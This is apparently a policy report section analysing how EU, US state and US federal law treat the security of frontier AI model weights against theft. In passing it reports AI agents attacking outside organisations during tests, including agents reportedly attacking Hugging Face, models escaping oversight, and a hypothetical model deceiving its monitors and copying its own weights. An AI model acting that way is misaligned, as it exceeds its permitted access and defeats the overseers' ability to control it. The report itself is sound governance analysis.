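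Alder, by contrast, has promised to stop OC4 attackers but has only SL3 security, so its safeguards don't meet its goal and it is breaking Measure 6.2. Birch has identical servers, locks and staff, yet it may be complying with the same measure. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to choose the lowest goal the AI Office will accept. Alder could reduce its legal risk by promising protection against OC3 attackers now and against OC4 attackers by a stated date, as its model becomes more capable. To avoid punishing ambition, the AI Office should challenge low goals before it pursues companies that have fallen short of high ones.

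Either of two steps could settle the dispute without amending the code. Birch could offer to add OC3 attackers to its goal. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can make such an offer legally binding under Article 93(3) of the Act if the company makes it during a formal dialogue about a systemic risk. Birch would then have its own binding minimum. Alternatively, the AI Office could publish guidance stating that every frontier developer should expect OC3 attackers. Signatories have agreed to interpret the code in line with the AI Office's guidance, so this would restore much of what the third draft required.

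### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for model developers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

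The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. These powers are better suited to products that are dangerous to use than to models that are poorly secured, because removing Birch's model from the EU market would leave the weights on Birch's servers, as easy to steal as before. An order to improve the servers' security would address the danger directly.

In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it can use formal powers when those discussions aren't enough. It has limited staff for either. Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and weight security is only part of their job.

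The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Most of these companies were probably not asked about weight security. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests and gives the figure of 30 for the set about copyright and training data. The other set asked about security against physical, human and AI-related risks, independent evaluations, and monitoring after release.

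The Commission didn't publish a list of the developers that received the security questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received none because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the German news agency dpa in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests.

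OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) also lists Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, and the Commission says most relevant developers have signed. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. Article 55 still applies to any Meta model with systemic risk, so Meta would have to show that its security is adequate without relying on the code. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period.

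The requests followed incidents in which AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, states that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesperson told AI developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort. By mid-October, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a sanction, according to Hardwareluxx. Information requests come early in the process. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, though this would reveal more about the model's capabilities than about who could steal it.

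Some experts told Euronews that the Act doesn't cover these incidents because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official replied that it could apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. A theft from a training cluster would raise a similar question, because the newest and most valuable weights usually belong to a model that isn't on the market yet. Commitment 6 explicitly covers a model's whole life, including development before launch. If the experts are right, a signatory's promise to protect those weights may go further than the Act requires, and a developer that hasn't signed may have no EU duty to protect them until launch.

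## Writing weight security into US state law

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that mentions model weights. The three laws cover unreleased weights, so they can apply to a model that never goes on the market, whereas the EU's AI Act may not. None of them sets a minimum level of security, but a large developer must publish how it protects its weights and then do what it published.

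### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its weight-security duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which are covered developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

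The revenue test exempts small companies, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a theft would be. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing could train a model as capable as its larger rivals' without having to tell the public how it protects the weights.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. One is its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Another is how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. The law doesn't specify which standards, attackers or controls the framework must cover.

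Suppose a company publishes this description: "We keep unreleased weights on a commercial cloud service. Staff log in with a password and a second factor, and the service records each login. We have not designed these measures to stop organised criminals or foreign states." This is roughly SL1, and a professional gang would probably defeat these measures. But the company complies, because the description covers the required subject and is accurate, and the company does what it says. A competitor with much better security could, like Alder under the EU code, be in breach because it promised more than it delivered.

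The attorney general could argue that the weak framework doesn't meet SB 53's definition of a framework, which is protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from how a developer stores a model. If a stolen copy could help someone make a biological weapon, poor storage is arguably part of the risk, and a framework that barely deals with storage doesn't usefully mitigate that risk. The company would reply that passwords stop amateurs, which is some mitigation, and that the statute doesn't specify how much is enough. The company probably has the better argument. The legislature did write that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it put those words in its findings, which impose no duty.

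A company can also lower its own standard without anyone's approval. It has 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification, so it could drop from SL3 to SL2 and tell the public a few weeks later.

A company can redact the published description where needed to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and its reasons, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Some redaction is sensible, because a list of monitoring tools would help a thief avoid them. Hiding which attackers the defence is meant to stop is harder to justify, since even the US nuclear regulator publishes a general description of the attackers that nuclear sites must defend against.

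### Penalties and how violations come to light

A large developer faces a civil penalty if it publishes no compliant framework, makes a materially false statement about its compliance, or fails to follow its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation, according to AGORA's archived copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Only the attorney general can sue, and a statement made reasonably and in good faith doesn't count as false.

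A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company SB 53 covers. The EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million for a company of any size. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so 100 servers without the promised encryption might be one violation or 100. But the state can act on a missing safeguard before a theft happens.

SB 53 creates no inspections, so the state depends heavily on employees to find out that a promised safeguard is missing. Staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents may tell the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, and the company may not retaliate. A security engineer who knows that half the promised encryption is missing can cite the company's published claim that it exists. But contractors lost this protection in late amendments, according to a bill analysis from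 the California Legislature. That is a significant loss for weight security, since contractors may well maintain the servers or guard the building.

### What counts as unreleased

SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased". The word matters most for a commercial chatbot, whose weights stay on the company's servers while millions of people use the model. If "unreleased" refers to the model, the company's duty to describe how it protects the weights ends when the chatbot launches. If it refers to the weights, the duty lasts until the company publishes them.

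Part of the statute supports the narrower reading. A developer that deploys a new model must publish a transparency report that includes the model's "release date". Deployment includes giving customers access online, so in that passage a model counts as released once customers can use it online.

The wider reading still seems better. "Unreleased" comes directly before "model weights", and a company that sells access to a chatbot releases the model's answers but not its weights. SB 53 also defines "deploy" as making a model available, and the legislature didn't use that term here. The narrower reading would also have the odd result that the duty lapses just as the company copies the weights onto many inference servers, where a thief has more chances to reach them. Under the act, courts are to interpret it liberally in favour of its purposes. The EU code of practice also uses "unreleased" in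 the wider sense.

A cautious company will describe its inference servers too. Drafters elsewhere can avoid the dispute by writing "weights that the developer has not made available for public download". California's review process may not fix the wording. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but that list doesn't include "unreleased".

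### When a developer must report a theft

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The enacted text leaves little room for another reading, so a developer could know that criminals had copied its best model and still not have to report the theft under this provision.

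Suppose criminals copy a company's weights in March and the company notices in April. In November, the criminals use the copy to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The company's duty to report begins only when it learns of the death and connects it with the theft. It may never make that connection, because the criminals run the model on their own machines. California would learn of the theft at least seven months after the company did, if at all.

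SB 53 also sets a 24-hour reporting deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft of model weights becomes one only after somebody has died or been hurt.

Two of the definition's three other categories also depend on harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that tricked its monitors and copied its own weights to an outside server could therefore trigger a report before it hurt anyone, whereas a spy's theft of the same weights would trigger one only if it led to harm.

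The value of the weights makes no difference either. One category covers harm from a catastrophe, including property losses above $1 billion, but only if a frontier model plays a specified part, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. A theft carried out by people therefore doesn't qualify, even if the weights are worth more than $1 billion.

The same bill's whistleblower provisions use a wider test, under which a weight theft is also a critical safety incident if it causes damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees have protection, but it doesn't change what the company must report. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of reported incidents, but legislators won't be able to tell from it how often developers lose weights.

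### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives July 2027 as the effective date, but the codified section, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), gives 1 January 2027.

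The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California's text closely. It uses the same thresholds, leaves "unreleased" undefined and applies the same injury test to weight theft. But New York requires the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", which would make the three-sentence description above harder to defend. The company could address that by writing a longer description, without improving its weak security.

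Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a company to describe its practices for securing unreleased weights, and to implement and comply with what it has described. The clause is the same as California's. Summaries disagree about whether the act requires safeguards or only a description of them. Nee describes a duty to adopt safeguards against theft, and Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) says that developers must mitigate cybersecurity risks.

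Illinois therefore requires a company only to have the safeguards it claims to have. The text implies that the company has some protection, since doing nothing would hardly count as a practice for securing weights. But the law doesn't set a fixed minimum level of security.

The act takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to publish and follow a framework begins a year later. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file with the state. The statement lists the developer's names, offices, owners and contacts, and doesn't cover its security.

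| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Minimum security level | None | None | None |
| Weight theft is reportable | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Usual deadline for reporting | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
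| Independent audit | Voluntary | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

Illinois's main addition is the audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. A large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance with the framework and transparency duties. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted framework, but the developer may require the auditor to do so on its premises and forbid notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

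This partly solves the redaction problem, because someone outside the company will compare the full description with the actual servers. How much an auditor can establish about resistance to theft is a separate question. Even a perfect audit under this act would measure the company only against its own promises, so the auditor could truthfully report that the SL1 company complied in full. An audit of a company that promised SL3 could be quite demanding.

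### California's voluntary auditors

An early draft of SB 53 also included annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The enacted version does not include these audits. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors.

SB 813 sets up state recognition for auditors, called independent verification organisations, that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. It gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

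An audit under SB 813 examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so an auditor could check whether a developer protects its weights as promised. But SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the system as voluntary.

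A developer might still want an audit to help defend itself in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A company whose stolen model had helped an attacker could use the audit to argue that it had been careful. How much this helps depends on which standards the agency recognises. If they only require auditors to check whether a company follows its own framework, a clean audit would be weak evidence that the framework was adequate.

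SB 813 also requires the agency to consider auditors' own "lapses in cybersecurity" when it writes procedures for suspending or removing their designation. Anyone who audits weight security learns a great deal about the defences, and a thief might find the auditor's files easier to steal than the developer's.

### From required protection to disclosure

California nearly adopted a stricter law, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill covered models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to train, and would have required their developers to set up governance programmes before training, according to another California Assembly analysis. The final bill would also have required reasonable cybersecurity protections, suited to the model's risks and to the threat from sophisticated attackers. An early text, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would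 have created a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certification reports.

SB 1047's requirement of "reasonable" protection was vague and didn't set a RAND level, but companies would not have set the standard themselves. A court could have decided that passwords and a cloud account were unreasonable protection for a dangerous model, even if the company described them honestly. Under SB 53, the court asks only whether the company described its protections truthfully and followed that description.

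Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a working group of experts. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, the group's final report strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, which the senator who wrote both bills then built into SB 53. Late amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York made a similar change after its governor had signed the law. Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026) explains that the December version prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk. The amended act has no such prohibition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, leaving $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for each later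 one.

The amendment also removed the best clause on weight theft in any of these laws. According to the National Law Review, the earlier text listed theft, unauthorised access, inadvertent release and escape of model weights as safety incidents. An incident had to be evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, but nobody had to have been hurt. Under that wording, the company in the hospital example would probably have had to report in April.

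### What disclosure can achieve

The California legislature justified SB 53 in its opening findings by noting that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but their reporting wasn't always consistent or sufficient. Officials also needed timely and accurate information. The law requires every large developer to publish a framework and keeps developers from quietly abandoning their frameworks. Employees can also report a company that breaks its promises.

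Disclosure also means a state doesn't have to settle the dispute among RAND's experts over SL4, which an emergency management office is poorly equipped to do. If companies describe their practices first, a legislature can later see what the better companies do and require some of it.

The first argument against disclosure is that few readers could use it to press a company for better security. Publishing information improves behaviour when readers can understand it and have a reason to act on it, as diners do with restaurant hygiene grades. A chatbot's customers gain little from better weight security, because a thief who copies the model doesn't interrupt their service. Most of the people a stolen model might hurt aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Few of them could tell from a redacted description whether a company's security met SL2 or SL3, and the laws don't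 require the company to state a level.

The laws also give the states little evidence of whether the practices developers describe work. If a developer loses control of its weights and nobody is injured, it can keep the same framework on its website, and the state may never learn that the framework failed. Cautious companies have a reason to promise less, as they do under the EU code.

These objections apply most to a careless company, which can comply without improving anything, and less to one that has already promised good security, because the law now holds it to that promise until it publishes a weaker one. So the laws help most with the weights that were already best protected. A clause like this invented example would strengthen them: "The framework shall state, without redaction, the most capable class of attacker that the developer's security would probably stop. The developer shall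 report any theft of unpublished weights within 72 hours of discovering it, whether or not the theft has caused injury."

New York may be able to adopt something similar without a new statute, provided that Congress doesn't override state laws. The RAISE Act authorises an office in the Department of Financial Services to write implementing rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. Both sentences of the invented clause require only information, so they arguably fit. A rule requiring every large developer to reach SL3 would be much harder to defend, because the office's express power to add requirements covers only reporting and publication.

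## Setting security requirements at US federal level

Congress has not set a minimum level of weight security for every large US developer, though it could. Federal officials have instead used export controls, military contracts, executive orders and a voluntary agreement. Most of these measures deal with what a model can do or who may use it, so a developer could comply with them and still protect its weights badly. The main exception is a law on defence contracts, which names model weights and calls for stronger protection of the most capable systems.

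### Export controls

An export control limits what a company may send abroad, including software and technical data. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued one that regulated weights directly. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also set security conditions for keeping advanced chips and those weights in data centres abroad. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

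The rule would have left a large gap even if it had survived. A developer that kept its weights in American data centres exported nothing, so it needed no licence and had no security conditions to meet. A developer that also kept a copy in a foreign data centre could have complied with the rule while protecting the original at home less well than the copy.

In June 2026, the Trump administration used its export powers to cut off access to AI models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes an export control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, while *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) links the suspension to advanced cyber capabilities.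 Cutting off customers does not protect the weights, and neither does a recall under the EU's AI Act.

The government could use the same power to protect model weights. For example, it could let access resume only after an outside team had tried and failed to copy the weights. But an emergency order applies to one company at a time, and other companies don't learn from it what level of protection is enough. De Mooy notes that export rules have long used published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A published security level would likewise give developers notice of what is required.

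### Defence contracts

The annual defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025) orders the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems that the department acquires. The secretary must then amend the department's purchasing rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow it. Ferraro, in *CMMC for AI*, calls the provision "an important first". It covers model weights, source code, training data and details of algorithms, so it also protects some of the research know-how that the EU dropped from its code.

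The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's existing scheme for contractors' cybersecurity. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to extend schemes like CMMC and to draw on NIST's publications as far as it can, so that contractors could build on controls they already have.

The section requires something similar to RAND's levels, though it doesn't mention them. Protection must be proportional to the risk that theft of a system, or tampering with it, would pose to national security or foreign policy. The framework must give priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest tier must offer protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", which are the government systems that handle intelligence, military command and classified information. That suggests SL4 or SL5, but national security systems vary, and the Pentagon would have to specify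 which ones it meant.

The only fixed deadline in Section 1513 required the secretary to update the congressional defence committees within 180 days of enactment, by 16 June 2026. The framework must contain its own timetable, but the act sets no date for finishing the framework or changing the purchasing rules. The Pentagon could therefore have met the June deadline with an update that reported little progress. Section 1512 sets firmer deadlines. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the department had 180 days to write a cybersecurity policy for AI and had to report on threats and defences by 31 August 2026.

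The Pentagon may still take section 1513 seriously. Lawfare lists AI cybersecurity among the safety-related areas where the department and Congress appear to agree, and cites Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's support for AI "employed securely". But the act gives officials reasons to be lenient with contractors, because officials must tailor the requirements narrowly and weigh the downsides of slowing AI development.

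How much the section protects depends on what the Pentagon has "acquired". The definition of a covered system includes the trained system's weights, so when a developer sells the Pentagon a model, the requirements arguably apply to every copy the developer stores. The developer might answer that the Pentagon acquired only the copy on a government cloud. On that reading, the developer could keep an identical copy on its commercial servers with weaker protection, and a spy would target that copy. The Pentagon could prevent this by writing "every copy of the weights, wherever the contractor keeps it" into the purchasing rules.

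A developer's next model isn't covered until the Pentagon acquires it, even if it is more valuable than the current one. A developer can also avoid the requirements by not selling to the Pentagon. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* puts the Pentagon's 2025 spending on quickly adopting commercial AI at nearly $200 million. Even if one company had received all of it, that would be less than half of California's annual revenue threshold for a "large frontier developer".

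Another part of the same act applies to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for signals intelligence and the security of classified systems. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI from theft by "nation-state adversaries". The guidance must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, the parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary most, and ways to detect and recover from attacks.

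This guidance is voluntary, but it could help make up for the lack of a control catalogue for SL4, since few organisations know as much as the NSA about how states break into networks. However, the director may publish the guidance at a classified level and choose who receives it. An unclassified version would be much more useful to drafters, because a state legislature or civil court could hardly enforce a standard it wasn't allowed to read.

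### Executive orders and the unpublished review

A president can direct federal agencies without Congress, but can impose new duties on companies only by using powers that a statute already grants. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to have the Commerce Department make developers of the largest models report how they protected their weights. The duty was only to disclose these measures. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

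The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies work with developers to protect AI from hackers and insiders. It also recommended technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The plan addressed these recommendations to agencies and imposed no duties on developers.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary review of new models. The NSA's director uses classified tests to help decide how capable a model must be at cyber operations to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

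The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the access that a developer gives the government. Officials who examine a model may have to follow strict security rules, but the order sets none for the developer's own servers. The review could also add a target for thieves, because the Congressional Research Service warns that malicious actors might attack the federal systems that collect sensitive details about models.

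A separate presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, comes closer to addressing weight security. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. The work could include shared intelligence, joint testing and technical support. This help might considerably improve a company's defences, but companies can decline it.

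The White House discussed its review framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish it, according to Semafor. Semafor's columnist defends the secrecy. He thinks the government has little to hide yet, because the science of judging these models is immature, and that it mainly wants a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would keep private anyway. De Mooy accepts classified tests but wants the government to publish what triggers a review, how long it can last and how a developer can appeal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise argues that people shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith".

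Secrecy would be a bigger problem for a security requirement than for a test. A developer can submit a model for testing without knowing exactly how officials will examine it, but it needs to know what a security standard requires in order to meet it. The government could tell each developer privately, but then customers, states and outside assessors couldn't use the standard. The nuclear rules avoid this by classifying only the details of the attacker.

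The review may also be less voluntary than it looks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" and points to the institutions being built around it. De Mooy reports that OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks, and thinks developers probably expect resisting to harm them more than complying. That expectation would be reasonable after the shutdown of Anthropic's models. Officials could use the same pressure to ask for better weight security. A company might well agree, but without a public text, outsiders could not check whether it had done what it promised.

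### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* describes it as a voluntary agreement that left open the possibility of regulation but relied largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. Companies had also made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023.

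An outside audit would be more reliable than a company's own word. But a safety auditor might examine only how a model behaves, and not who could steal it. Even an audit of weight security would have the same limit as Illinois's if there were no agreed security level to audit against.

State law could help enforce a signatory's promise. If a large developer included the accord's audits in the framework that California requires it to publish, it would have to carry them out or face a penalty, at least until it amended the framework.

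### The case for voluntary measures

The administration prefers voluntary measures mainly for the sake of speed. Executive Order 14409 credits American leadership in AI partly to the government's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the country ahead. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that Trump withdrew an earlier draft in May, partly because its review period was longer.

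This argument is stronger against reviews before release than against weight security. A review can delay a finished product, while a company can improve its physical security and access controls while it keeps selling its models. A theft would also give a foreign competitor the lead that the administration wants to keep. Still, researchers work more slowly when they can't handle the weights directly, and SL5 would rule out most public products. RAND's schedule for SL3 suggests that a large company could manage that level.

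Some people in industry doubt that the government has the skills to oversee frontier models. Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the insurance company Cowbell, told Infosecurity Magazine that it "simply isn't equipped" to do so on its own. He suggested a body funded by AI companies and backed by regulatory authority. He objects to government staff doing all the checking, and Congress could address that by setting a binding security level and letting private assessors do the inspections.

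Critics of the voluntary approach don't trust companies to set their own rules. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and FAR.AI, asked for binding standards written by the government and mandatory independent audits. They cited incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight, and argued that neither lawmakers nor the public can tell whether companies keep their security commitments. The Congressional Research Service says that under the June order, major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could cover too few models, or the review could be too short to find the risks.

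The incidents in the letter are mostly about how models behave, so they are only indirect evidence about theft. Nevo gives two reasons that apply directly to weights. First, a company bears only part of the harm from a compromised model. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model to exploit during a war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Second, a developer that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. A binding minimum would reduce the second problem because every covered company would have to pay for the same level of protection.

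OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require frontier developers, and the services that run models for others, to secure the systems they control. It also supports stronger cybersecurity standards across the industry, citing the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. The request would be easier to turn into law if it specified an attacker to defend against or a required security level, but it makes it harder to argue that the industry as a whole rejects any federal security duty.

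### Which agency could do the work

A federal requirement would need one agency to describe the attackers, one to write the controls and one to check the results. NIST already writes control catalogues, including SP 800-53 and the unfinished COSAiS overlays. It usually publishes its work but doesn't enforce it.

The NSA is best placed to describe the attackers. Executive Order 14409 already lets its director decide which models are covered, and section 6601 makes it responsible for guidance on theft by states. Having it inspect companies would be awkward, though, because those with foreign customers may hesitate to show an intelligence agency every weakness in their defences, and the agency's secrecy would make its findings hard to use in court.

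The Commerce Department also has a small centre for testing AI, which was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. It has stopped publishing its research. RAND assumes that a state might spend up to $10 million, as much as CAISSI's annual budget, on a single OC4 operation against one developer.

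Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political staff could alter or mute its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Such interference would be a serious concern for an agency that inspected the security of model weights, because its reports could embarrass companies the White House regards as national champions.

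### Nevo's programme to reach SL5

Nevo proposes that the government first make strong security possible and decide later whether to require it, an approach he calls "optionality". The National Security Council and the White House science office would lead a programme over two or three years to prepare security tools, with help from the defence, commerce and energy departments, the intelligence agencies and others. If a model then became critical to national security, the tools would be ready, and the government could require, subsidise or encourage their use.

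The work falls into five areas:

- **Software:** Government specialists would help developers audit their code and replace insecure parts. The defence research agency DARPA would fund methods for proving mathematically that important software behaves as intended.
- **Hardware:** Agencies would share or license technology that protects equipment from tampering and from leaking signals, and would trace the supply chain for AI chips.
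- **Personnel:** Federal agencies would develop screening for staff with sensitive access, which might require changes to employment law.
- **Facilities:** The Pentagon or the Department of Energy would build small pilot sites for running models, followed by full-scale SL5 data centres.
- **Security operations:** The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would stage attacks on important AI systems every quarter, including physical break-ins and unknown software flaws. Developers would have to fix critical findings quickly.

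The staged attacks would produce evidence that almost no private assessor could produce, because commercial testers rarely have a stock of previously unknown security flaws or the right to imitate a foreign intelligence service.

The facilities would be the main expense. Nevo estimates that the full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own and run them through partnerships with companies, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The pilot sites would be cheaper and could be used in an emergency to secure a model found to be dangerous after training. RAND's later work on secure data centres makes the pilots look feasible.

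The programme wouldn't oblige any developer to move its weights into one of these facilities. Nevo's argument about competition implies that a company might not use the strongest tools because its rivals don't. Congress could fund the programme and, at the same time, make its use compulsory for models that meet a set condition, such as being able to help substantially with building a biological weapon. Developers would then know in advance when they had to move their weights, and the facilities would be more likely to have users.

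### Bills and drafts in Congress

Few of the federal proposals from the second half of 2026 deal directly with weight theft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a draft by Senate negotiators. The Congressional Research Service described the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in July, when it was still a discussion draft. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* covers a House bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress.

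| Proposal | Main provisions | Would it protect weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | A duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models | Possibly, if careless storage breaches the duty of care |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Transparency, independent audits and security testing | It depends on whether the tests cover a company's defences as well as its models |
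| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | NSA review before a model is deployed | No, the review examines what the model can do |
| Anthropic's draft | Risk tests, published safety plans and regular outside evaluation | Possibly, through the safety plan |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Government hazard levels, required safeguards and federal examiners inside companies | Yes, examiners would check protection from theft |

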